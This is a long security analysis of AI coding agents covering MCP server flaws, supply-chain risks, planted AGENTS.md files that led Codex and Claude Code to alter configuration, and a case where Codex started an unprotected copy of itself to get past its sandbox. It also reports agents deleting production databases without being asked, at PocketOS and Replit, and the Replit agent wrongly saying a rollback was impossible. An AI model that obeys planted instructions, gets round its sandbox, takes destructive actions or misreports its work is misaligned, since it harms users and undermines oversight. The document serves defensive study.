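| OpenCode (no CVE) | Coding agent | 1.0.137 to 1.18.32, on Windows and the Windows Subsystem for Linux | 1.18.33 | 9.8 (the finder's proposal) |

The mcp-remote flaw undermined the main safety advantage of a remote server, which normally cannot access files on a user's laptop. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) showed that a malicious remote server could run commands on the machine that connected to it. The attacker fully controlled the commands on Windows but had less control on macOS and Linux. JFrog advises updating mcp-remote and connecting only to trusted servers over encrypted connections. Without encryption, someone on the same local network could impersonate the server.

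Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* includes the mcp-remote flaw in a series about attacks on "actual organizations and developers". However, the CVE record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed no known exploitation on the day of disclosure. Docker's account deserves some caution because the company sells a container product for MCP servers.

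*Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes a flaw in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's own testing tool. Part of the tool accepted requests without checking who sent them, so a developer who had it running could lose control of the machine by visiting a malicious website, even with no model or malicious server involved. Anthropic's fix requires a secret session token by default and rejects requests from unknown websites. Lumelsky reported the flaw in April 2025, but another researcher had already reported it in March, and Tenable also describes discovering it. Attackers could have found the flaw too, since several researchers did so within weeks.

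The OpenCode flaw closely resembled the one in mcp-remote. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) reports that a malicious or hijacked remote server could run code when the developer signed in to it, but not merely by being in the configuration. OpenCode used an outdated version of a common package for opening web pages, although someone had reported the risk in that package in 2023. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) had already reported sign-in flaws with a similar effect in Claude Code and Gemini CLI, so this kind of mistake was known more than a year before OpenCode fixed its flaw.

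Pillar Security reported the OpenCode flaw on 29 August 2026, and Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed it 30 days later. But Anomaly described the change as routine code cleanup and didn't request a CVE, so scanners don't flag the vulnerable versions. Its policy is that MCP servers chosen by the user are "outside our trust boundary".

That policy makes sense for a local server, which can run code on the machine even without the flaw. It makes much less sense for a remote server. A developer may choose one precisely because it runs elsewhere, and an attacker can later take over even a server that was trustworthy at first.

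OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* lists a flaw in every version of MarkItDown, a project with 121,000 stars on GitHub. The flaw exposes local files and has no CVE.

### How an MCP server differs from an ordinary package

Most of this is the familiar supply-chain problem. Ordinary packages also run with the user's permissions, and attackers were impersonating popular packages and maintainers were abandoning them long before MCP existed. If `postmark-mcp` had been an ordinary email library, the same line of code would have stolen the same messages. Koi argues that MCP servers are different because an AI assistant uses them hundreds of times without scrutiny, but a company's invoicing program also sends hundreds of emails without scrutiny.

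One difference is that the agent may now choose the software. A developer who searches for a GitHub server today will probably find the current one, but a model may recommend whichever was common in its training data. Attackers can't easily change what a model has learned, but they can look for flaws in the old packages it keeps recommending.

The model also supplies the server's inputs. In ordinary software, a programmer decides which values to pass to a browser library, and may never pass anything an outsider wrote. An agent builds those values after reading web pages and bug reports. Anyone who can get the model to read their text may therefore be able to trigger a bug that would be hard to trigger in a library, as with the Puppeteer server.

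Finally, MCP servers are harder for security teams to detect. Scanners usually read a project's dependency file, which doesn't list servers started through `npx`. In laptop monitoring software, starting one of these servers appears as a trusted program downloading a public package, which happens all day on developers' machines. The fake crypto tools were even harder to spot because users copied them from GitHub rather than installing them from a package registry.

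These differences make familiar mistakes more likely and harder to notice, but the usual defences still apply. The table shows how three of these defences would have worked in each case.

| Case | Allowlist of reviewed servers | Pinned version | Isolated server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Lighter and Aster tools | Blocks them | No help, because they were malicious from the start | Keeps the malware from the user's files and clipboard |
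| postmark-mcp | Blocks it if the reviewer checks the publisher | Blocks the harmful update | No help, because the copies leave through the email service |
| Deprecated servers | Blocks them | Keeps the flaws | Limits what an attacker's commands can reach |
| mcp-remote | Keeps out unknown remote servers, but not a hijacked one | Keeps the flaw until someone updates | Limits what an attacker's commands can reach |
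| MCP Inspector | No help, because no server was at fault | Keeps the flaw until someone updates | Limits the damage if the Inspector itself is isolated |
| OpenCode | Keeps out unknown remote servers, but not a hijacked one | Keeps the flaw until someone updates | No help, because the flaw was in the host |

### Registries and allowlists

A public directory helps people find servers, but a listing is weak evidence of safety. MCP Servers, a community directory, lists more than 9,800 servers. It labels some as official, which is useful for avoiding an impostor, but it also sells some of its featured places to sponsors. If a careful review took two hours, reviewing every server in the directory once would take

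9,800 × 2 = 19,600 hours,

or about ten people working full time for a year, and most servers would have changed by the time they finished.

AI can do part of the work of screening MCP servers for flaws. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* scanned 19,000 servers and gave 2,287 of the suspected flaws to an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The agent kept 438 for people to check, which cut the manual work by about 80%. A registry could afford this screening, but it is better suited to accidental bugs than to malicious servers like `postmark-mcp`, where the harmful line was a valid use of an email feature.

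Registries could also verify who publishes a server. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) proposes a chain of up to six checks, including whether the files are intact, whether the claimed publisher signed them and whether the registry vouches for the package. A package must pass every check in the chosen mode, and the installer always runs the quickest three. Automatic checks matter because agents almost never verify anything unprompted. Tying the name `postmark-mcp` to the company Postmark would have stopped the impostor, but it would not stop a dishonest developer who used an original name.

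A company can be stricter than a public registry by keeping an allowlist of the only servers its developers may use. At the same rate, a company that needs 30 servers can review them in 60 hours. The reviewer can confirm each server's publisher, check that the project is still active and name a replacement if it isn't. An allowlist would have kept developers from using most of the fake and abandoned servers described here.

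An allowlist inconveniences developers who need an unusual server. MCP's appeal is that any application can use any server immediately, but with an allowlist, someone has to approve the server first. If approval takes a week, some developers will write their own connector or run the server without asking.

The company also has to enforce the list outside the host's settings. An agent with a shell can run `npx` or copy a repository from GitHub by itself, so a list that covers only the agent's MCP configuration doesn't stop it from running unlisted servers. Routing package downloads through a company mirror prevents the agent from fetching these servers with `npx`. Blocking servers copied from GitHub requires limits on which code may run, and these get in the way of developers, who download and run code as part of their work.

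### Pinned versions and waiting periods

An allowlist entry should name an exact version as well as a package. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides a server's life into creation, operation and update, and a review at installation does not cover later updates. PolicyLayer's *Compromised MCP server package* warns that a single malicious release can reach every agent whose configuration requests the latest version. A narrow version range is not much better, because, as Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* points out, attackers in other npm incidents published their code as small updates, which such ranges accept automatically.

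Pinning also delays fixes, so one compromise is to wait before adopting new versions, except for announced security updates. The malicious `postmark-mcp` appeared on 17 September 2025, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, listed it nine days later. A company that waited 14 days would not have installed it.

The exception depends on developers announcing their security fixes. Anomaly presented the OpenCode fix as routine tidying, so a company with this policy would have waited the full 14 days with a critical flaw in its coding agent. Silent fixes leave users who delay updates as a precaution exposed for longer, which is a good reason to request a CVE even when the developer considers the attack out of scope.

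### Running servers in isolation

Isolation limits the damage when review and pinning fail. Servers are often sandboxed in a container, which gives a program its own set of files. If a user had run one of the fake crypto tools in a container with no private folders and a connection only to the exchange, the malware would have had little data to steal and no way to send it to the attacker.

Some servers are easier to confine than others. One that looks up exchange data needs access to a single network address and no files, so a developer can confine it in a few minutes. A server that edits code needs the project folder, and a browser server needs much of the internet. OX Security advises against giving any server full disk access or a shell unless its function requires it. If software has no patched version, OX recommends switching it off or keeping outside input away from it. Keeping outside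 input away from the Puppeteer server would defeat its purpose, which is to read web pages, so the sensible choice there is a maintained replacement.

Isolation does not stop a server from abusing the access it needs for its job. `postmark-mcp` needed to reach Postmark and hold a token for sending email, and that access was enough to steal every message sent through it. Koi recommends searching email logs for the hidden recipient, which works only after someone has discovered the theft. A company could instead have its email system reject hidden copies to outside addresses, but it would need to make an exception for each employee or program that legitimately sends them.

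## Files that change which tools an agent loads

A coding agent can gain a new MCP server without its user adding one, because the list of servers is in an ordinary file that the agent can often edit. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported an attempt to exploit this on a customer's computer.

### Instruction files and configuration files

An instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, tells an agent in plain language, for example, how to run a project's tests or which folders to leave alone. Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and several other agents read `AGENTS.md`. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md` and, since September 2026, uses `AGENTS.md` if there is no `CLAUDE.md`, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). NVIDIA points out that agents treat these instructions as trusted context by design.

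A host's configuration file can list the MCP servers to connect to and, for each local server, the command that starts it. The host simply applies these settings, whereas a model may decline to follow an instruction file. Adding a local server to the list therefore makes the host run a program on the developer's machine every time the agent starts. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) sorts the files that agents trust into those that execute, instruct, connect and extend. An entry for a local MCP server does at least two of these, since it connects the agent to a tool by executing a command.

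Teams have a good reason to keep both kinds of file in the project's repository. Suppose that 12 developers use the same five servers. If each of them configures the servers separately, the team needs

12 × 5 = 60 set-ups,

and has to repeat 12 of them whenever one server's address changes. With a shared file, one developer writes five entries and the others receive them with the code. A new colleague can start work on the first morning with the same tools and conventions as everyone else. But anyone who can change the shared file can also influence what runs on 12 machines.

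### From one bad session to every later one

A new session starts with an empty context, so planted text from the previous session normally no longer affects the agent. But if the agent can edit its own configuration and obeys planted text once, it can add a server that the host will start in the next session before the developer types anything. The attacker doesn't need to fool the model again, and switching to a more resistant model would not remove the server.

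Persistence can turn a rare mistake into a common problem. Suppose that an agent meets planted text in every session and obeys it 1% of the time. If nothing carries over, an average of one session in 100 goes wrong. If the first mistake changes the configuration for good and nobody notices, every session from then on is affected, and the average rises to

100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37 sessions.

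Instruction files can also carry an attack into later sessions, although the model has to obey them each time. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) describes a demonstration by NVIDIA in which a malicious software package wrote an `AGENTS.md` file during a routine build. The file affected every later Codex session in that repository, and Codex followed its instructions to insert five-minute delays into the program it was writing.

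Hyrax (2026) cites a finding by the security company AppSentinels that at least eight major coding tools had shown the same problem by July 2026. In each, an agent followed instructions in untrusted text and changed a configuration file, which relaxed a safeguard and allowed commands to run.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, begins with an alert from a customer's machine, where Forever's monitoring software had stopped a coding agent from installing `function-color`, an npm package known to be malicious. The researchers traced the request to an `AGENTS.md` file in the user's Downloads folder that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. The agent had started in that folder and followed the file's instructions.

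Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever showed that a web page can save a file in Downloads without a click and set both its name and its contents. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's test page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default and showed only a notification, while Brave asked first. A person might notice the download, but often nobody is watching when an agent opens a real browser, which happens in about a quarter of the agent sessions that Forever monitors.

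Coding agents are supposed to follow the instructions in their project, but they give the same trust to the Downloads folder, where outsiders can place files through the browser. Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` only in a folder it trusts, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Claude Code also looks for `AGENTS.md` in every folder above the one where it starts, so someone who unpacks a project inside Downloads and opens it there could load a planted file from Downloads.

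Forever reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. These customers are companies, so one employee may be enough for a company to count. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* reports that Claude Code alone started there more than 1,300 times on customers' machines, which suggests that the practice is not rare. People do it to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded.

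The harm the file would have done is also unclear. According to David, `function-color` belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file relied on a program that comes with macOS. Forever stopped the installation before any code ran.

### What Codex and Claude Code did

Forever then reproduced the attack in an isolated virtual machine. It gave Codex the attacker's original file and wrote a similar one for Claude Code.

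| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The `AGENTS.md` from the customer's computer | A `CLAUDE.md` written by the researchers |
| Change to the configuration | Added an MCP server to the settings for the whole computer | Changed the project's settings so that requests to the model went to the researchers' server |
| Success rate | Ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts | Changed the settings in about half of attempts; ran code in the same session in about a fifth |
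| What persisted | The added server loads in every later session, in any folder | Later sessions in that folder keep sending requests and the user's login token to the researchers |

The two sets of figures don't show that Claude Code is safer than Codex, because the tests used files with different instructions. Most of the Codex tests also used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and Forever ran the real package only once. Sources disagree about what the Claude Code rate of about half measures. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* gives it as the rate for running code, whereas KIberblick and *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* give it as the rate for changing the settings.

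The attack on Claude Code did not require an MCP server. Forever used the captured login token with Anthropic's real service, which treated the researchers as the user. In the next session, the researchers' server could also answer in place of the model and send the agent commands to run. In the Codex tests, the sandbox blocked the installation's network access, but Codex started a second copy of itself with protections switched off.

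Deleting the planted file does not undo any of this. The user also has to remove the altered settings and replace the login token, which otherwise keeps working for whoever has it.

### Is there anything to patch?

As of 2 November 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared to have responded publicly to the research. Both companies generally advise users to start agents in a project's own directory. Forever Security argues that the companies have nothing to patch, because their agents work as intended when they obey an instruction file. It compares such an agent to a browser that displays a phishing page.

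Forever is right that vendors cannot make agents ignore instruction files without making them much less useful. But an agent can follow a project's guidelines without permission to change the list of servers for the whole computer, and a host could ask the user to approve that change separately. Forever's tests support this, since Claude Code normally needs approval to change the settings and often refused to do so. A host could also treat Downloads as untrusted every time, which would add one click for people who tidy the folder with an agent. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so it benefits if customers believe that vendors cannot fix the problem.

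Meanwhile, users can protect themselves by moving a downloaded file to an empty folder and starting the agent there. This takes a few seconds, but they have to remember to do it.

### An approval that outlasted the change

In August 2025 the security company Check Point disclosed a flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54136, that affected teams with shared configuration files. Cursor required each developer to approve an MCP server the first time it appeared in a project. It tied the approval to the server's name and did not require a new one if the server's command changed. Once colleagues had approved a harmless command, someone with write access to the repository could replace it with a malicious one. Cursor would then run the new command whenever one of those colleagues opened the project.

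The attacker had to be a team member or control a member's account, which makes the flaw less dangerous than one any stranger can exploit. But someone with that access would normally have to get malicious code past review and wait for somebody to run it. A one-line configuration change attracts less attention, and Cursor ran the command automatically.

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, released in July 2025, by asking for approval again after any change to a server's entry. Pinning the server's tool descriptions would not have been enough, because the command in the entry runs before Cursor can check them.

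### Pinned plugins that nobody checked

On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, which affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Plugins for these agents can bundle instructions, scripts and MCP servers. A marketplace pins a reviewed plugin to one commit (a saved state of the code with its own hash) to prevent the plugin from changing later.

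AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin already installed could become malicious without any action by the user.

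An attacker still needed control of a repository, but AIR gives evidence that this is realistic. Its earlier research found that repository takeovers had affected 925 skills, a simpler kind of add-on, used by 134,000 agents. AIR's claim that Plugin4Shell is the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem is less convincing, because `postmark-mcp` had exploited automatic trust in updates a year earlier. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, which it says was not affected.

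AIR had told the vendors about the flaw in June. Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by the time of disclosure. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it and directed users to the newer Antigravity. Because the missing check was in the agents, marketplaces could offer only partial protection, by refusing plugins from certain code-hosting services.

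Cursor and the four agents in Plugin4Shell all ran something other than what a person had approved, but Cursor's fix creates more work for users. Cursor had no record of the approved command to compare with the new one. It now detects changes, but a developer has to judge each one. The agents in Plugin4Shell already had the hash of the approved code. Comparing it with the hash of the code they had received takes a fraction of a second and requires no action from the user.

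Verified pins would also help against a stolen publishing account. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, under Anthropic's verified account. Cursor updates extensions automatically by default. It estimated that at most 5,000 users were affected. The malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded, sent details of the computer to the attacker and tried to set up remote access. An Anthropic employee said that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace and that Anthropic's own systems were not compromised. By 2 November, neither company had explained how it happened. As with the altered agent settings, installing the clean version did not remove what the malicious one left behind.

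### The cost of trust dialogs

Some hosts prompt the user to confirm that they trust a folder before loading its configuration. A developer who answers no loses the project's shared servers and settings and has to recreate the useful ones by hand, which few people will do for a project they need to work on. The prompt also appears when the developer first opens the folder and knows least about it.

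A developer's decision to trust a folder can also go out of date. For example, trusting Downloads may be safe until a website saves a file there. A host could ask again whenever an instruction or configuration file appears or changes, but in an active project many routine updates would then trigger a question.

Folder warnings cover only some of the files that influence an agent. The Hacker News (2026) reports that project configuration files trigger Claude Code's warning but a README does not, and that researchers used a README to get an agent to run a malicious program. A warning also works only if the host waits for the user's answer. *CVE-2025-59536* (Jerry, 2026) describes flaws, disclosed in February 2026, in how Claude Code handled project configuration. The most serious flaw let a project's code run before the user accepted the trust dialog.

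### Protected files and repeated approval

A stronger safeguard is to prevent the agent from editing its own configuration at all. The developer then has to add servers by hand, which can be fiddly, and agents are good at this kind of chore. But most developers add a server far less often than they start a session. If it happens twice a month and takes ten minutes each time, the restriction costs

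2 × 10 = 20 minutes a month.

Not letting the agent edit these files is a small inconvenience, worth accepting to keep one bad session from affecting all the later ones. A compromise is to let the agent propose the new entry and have the user paste it in.

The operating system has to enforce the restriction, because an agent with a shell can change a settings file without using its editing tool. The restriction also has to cover any programs the agent starts, including copies of itself. Even then, malware that the user runs separately can edit the file. Trent describes malware of the Shai-Hulud family that added its own commands to Claude Code's settings, where they could remain after the infected package was removed.

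Cursor now requires every developer to approve every change, which has the same drawback as requiring this for tool descriptions. The remedy is also the same, to have one person review changes for the whole team. GitHub can enforce this review for a shared configuration file because it lets a project name who must approve changes to particular files. Each developer's host would then accept the reviewed version and request approval only for local differences. A developer who wants to try a new server before the review can keep it in a personal configuration.

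Central review works less well for instruction files than for server commands. A reviewer can quickly notice a changed command and look up what the new one does, but teams revise written guidance more often, and a harmful sentence can look like a sensible engineering rule, as it did in the file that Forever found.

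## The deletion of PocketOS's production database

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. No attacker was involved, and the agent did not use an MCP server.

The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April, but some reports wrongly date it a day later. For example, Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

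### From a staging task to a deleted disk

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

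To do that, the agent needed a token. It found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database. Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line program. The token could also delete volumes, which Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew. Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so they appeared to be gone too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

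On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored the old copy and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It recovered the data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got the data back within 30 minutes of finding out. By then, PocketOS had been without its current data for about two days.

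### What the agent wrote afterwards

Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the central facts. However, several details come from Crane's account, without other confirmation, and one comes only from text that the agent generated later.

| Event | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A valid request to Railway's API deleted a production volume | Crane and Railway agree, and both published the command |
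| The token came from a file on the user's machine | Crane and Railway agree |
| The token covered the whole account | Railway |
| PocketOS had created the token only to manage domains | Crane |
| The agent was working on staging when it met a credential mismatch | Crane |
| The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent's later text |

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane and many headline writers called this reply a confession.

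The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model explains its actions by generating text that fits its context. Here, that context contained the rules, the commands and their result. The model can describe those accurately, as could anyone reading the same log, but it has no reliable record of what led it to produce the earlier command, and an invented reason would sound as convincing as a true one. Futurism calls Crane's account "not wholly reliable" because it depends so heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

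The agent's answer is also overstated. The one safety rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a disk through a web request clearly goes against the spirit of that rule, but the rule didn't mention disks. Crane sensibly concludes from this that written rules for a model are "advisory, not enforcing".

Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* offers a possible explanation for how a step meant for staging reached production. It distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment, such as staging. The agent's request named a volume. If staging and production had instances of the same volume, deleting it could have removed both, but Railway did not confirm or rule this out in its reply.

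### A direct request instead of an MCP call

The agent contacted Railway's API with `curl`, a common program for sending web requests. On Railway's forum, document8n wrote in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* that Cursor had used Railway's command-line program while in plan mode, a read-only setting. Crane's account does not support either detail.

Crane warned customers about Railway's MCP server, arguing that it used the same authorisation model as the stray token. Railway had promoted the server on 23 April, the day before the deletion. Railway's documentation from May describes a narrower model, in which users log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets a short-lived token. The server then had seven tools, none of which deleted a volume directly.

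Abdelwahab errs in the other direction by writing that the predefined tools make it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". One of the seven tools passes a plain-language request to Railway's own agent, which has many more tools. That summer, a customer reported in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux) that Railway's agent had connected a new program to the production database and overwritten the data. The MCP server has also gained tools since May, including one that deletes backups, and Railway advises keeping the server away from critical environments where possible.

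Even the strictest MCP settings would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent would still have had a shell and access to a file containing a token for the whole account. A company that restricts its MCP tools also has to find the credentials left in files on its developers' machines.

Railway's current default makes this harder because its MCP connection reuses the login that the command-line program stores on the machine. The developer doesn't have to log in twice, and the token stays out of the editor's settings, but an agent with shell access can use the same login through the command-line program.

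### How the blame divides

The model responded to a login problem by deleting the production database, which nobody had asked it to do. Asking Crane about the problem would have taken perhaps a minute. Crane stresses that PocketOS was paying for the best model available, because vendors might otherwise tell him to buy a better one.

Crane also blames Cursor, whose documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production. The guardrails didn't stop the command that deleted the database, but Crane's post leaves out which approval settings PocketOS used, so it is hard to tell whether a protection malfunctioned or never applied.

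Railway accepts much of its share of the blame. Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to create a token gave the token more access than the work required. Crane is right that no Railway token could be limited to particular operations, such as managing domains. But he goes too far in calling every token "effectively root", since Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project.

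The instant deletion is harder to excuse, because Railway already knew how to avoid it. Eight months before the PocketOS incident, Railway had introduced a 48-hour period for undoing deletions (*Restore Deleted Volumes*, 2025). It covered deletions made in the dashboard but not those made through the API, which programs use. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the incident, another customer lost a volume through the same API call. A Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

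PocketOS was also at fault for leaving a powerful token where the agent could read it and for having no recent backup outside Railway. Crane says the company would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. But even a token that could only remove domains could have taken customers' sites offline, so it deserved better protection anyway. Railway's documentation did warn that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and a customer, tlonny, had raised the problem about a year earlier in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, treats the poorly supervised agent as "only one ingredient" of the disaster.

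Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that such cases are failures of tools, not of agents. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database tools, and the argument understates the model's role. But it explains the damage at PocketOS well, because Railway's API would have deleted the database just as quickly if a tired employee or a faulty script had sent the same request. Railway therefore seems to bear the largest share of the responsibility.

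### Would a narrower token or a separate account have helped?

A token limited to staging should have been unable to delete the production volume. But PocketOS had created this token to manage domains, presumably those of its live services, so a staging token would not have worked. Railway's narrowest token covers one environment in one project, and a token for the production environment could probably still have deleted the volume.

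A token that could only change domains would have stopped the deletion. Railway still doesn't offer one, judging by its *Public API*, which lists the same account, workspace and project tokens. It has no read-only tokens either. When a customer, dimau, asked for a read-only token in August 2026 in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, the accepted answer suggested Railway's MCP server and written instructions for the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, although written instructions had already failed to protect PocketOS.

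According to Railway, apps that log in on a user's behalf can request viewer access instead of member or admin access. This option doesn't limit what someone can do with an old token in a file.

A separate production account would have prevented the deletion if its credentials had stayed off the developer's machine. PocketOS kept staging and production in separate environments, but its account-wide token gave access to both. With two accounts, a token from the staging account could not have reached production. The domain token would then belong in the production account, where a deployment system or a single administrator could use it.

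The drawback is that when something breaks in production, the agent can't look at the live system, so a developer has to fetch the relevant logs or reproduce the fault in staging. This is a modest burden for a company with an established release process, but a greater one for a very small company, where the same person writes the code, runs the servers and answers customers, and may need the agent's help most during an outage.

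### Delayed deletion and independent backups

Delayed deletion would have kept the outage short, though it would not have prevented it. Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes, so with a 48-hour undo period he could have restored the volume himself that afternoon.

Delaying deletion requires less of the developer than any of the other safeguards. The developer doesn't have to predict which token the agent might find or respond to extra prompts during ordinary work. However, Railway has to store the data for two more days, and customers who want to erase something immediately have to wait.

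Two days can still be too short. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the interval is

7 + 24 + 24 + 9 = 64 hours,

which is 16 hours too late. Railway emails the customer a link for restoring the volume, which helps if somebody reads email at the weekend. PocketOS would have been safe because its customers needed their bookings on Saturday.

The undo period also covers only deleted volumes. In the thread *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a customer who had accidentally replaced a volume in May learned that there was "no path forward" if it had been wiped instead of deleted. An agent that empties or overwrites a database table leaves the volume in place, so there is no deleted volume to restore.

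Independent backups also cover these cases. They would have limited the loss, though they would not have prevented the deletion or all of the downtime. With a daily copy, PocketOS would have had to reconstruct at most one day of bookings by hand, instead of about 90 days' worth.

A backup copy has to be somewhere the agent's credentials cannot reach. PocketOS would also have lost access to any daily backups on the same volume. Railway recommends that customers also make logical dumps, which are exports of the database's contents that they control. A dump takes some storage and an hour or two to set up, and it creates another copy of customers' data to protect.

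Railway keeps its own off-site copies for events such as a fire in a data centre. Abdelwahab cites them in explaining the recovery, but other customers can't count on the same help. When denseflux asked for the overwritten database back, Railway replied automatically that it does not restore data after "user-initiated actions".

### A confirmation that the agent cannot give

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would not meet that standard, because an agent can type the name too. An approval request sent to someone's phone or email would have stopped the deletion if the recipient had read it.

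Abdelwahab points out that automated release systems rely on the API to carry out valid requests immediately. Suppose a company creates and deletes 30 temporary test databases a day. Its staff wouldn't want to approve each deletion on a phone. But it might delete a production database only once a year, so requiring approval just for production deletions would take almost no time. The service, rather than the agent, would have to distinguish production databases from test ones.

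A weaker form of confirmation is to hold changes until a person reviews them, as Railway's dashboard does for its own agent. In May, a customer reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that the agent had erased a production volume. Railway replied that, according to the customer's screenshots, the agent had proposed the removal, but the change was marked as discarded and had never taken effect.

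That protection works because Railway's agent submits its changes for review. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to the API, which had no review step. Confirmations built into an MCP server likewise apply only to calls that go through the server.

### What Railway and Cursor changed

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced that the API now has the same 48-hour undo period as the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays deleting the volume's backups. Railway's *Backups* and the token documentation show that other weaknesses remain.

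| | On 24 April 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a volume in the dashboard | 48 hours to undo | No change |
| Deleting a volume through the API | Immediate | 48 hours to undo |
| Backups of a volume deleted through the API | Appeared lost at once | Railway delays their deletion |
| Wiping a volume | Deletes all its backups | No change |
| Limiting a token to certain operations | Not possible | No change |

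Railway chose the fix that disrupts its customers least. It makes mistaken deletions reversible, and existing tokens and scripts keep working. Narrower tokens would have prevented more kinds of damage, such as an agent removing a domain or changing a password, but customers would have had to replace the broad tokens they already used.

Cursor does not appear to have announced any changes in response to the deletion. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Leib's article credits Cursor with new guardrails, but the blog post it cites describes Railway's guardrails.

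### Replit's deletion and later accidents

Another well-known case came before PocketOS. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent from Replit, which also hosts the finished apps. Lemkin reported on X that the agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives.

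The Replit agent already had access to the live database as part of the service, whereas the PocketOS agent had to find a token. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. That prevents the most direct way the same accident could happen again, but PocketOS also separated the two and still lost its data because one credential worked in both environments.

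Lemkin's case also gives a practical reason to distrust an agent's account of its own mistake. The agent told him that he could not roll the database back, but he tried anyway and the rollback worked.

Similar accidents have continued with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. These individual reports give no rate, so they can't show whether newer models make such mistakes less often, but they do show that working backups are still necessary with a recent model.

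Such losses also happen outside software companies. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, erasing months of work. Anything that valuable needs a tested backup. A monthly trial restore might take an hour and would reveal a broken backup while the original still exists.

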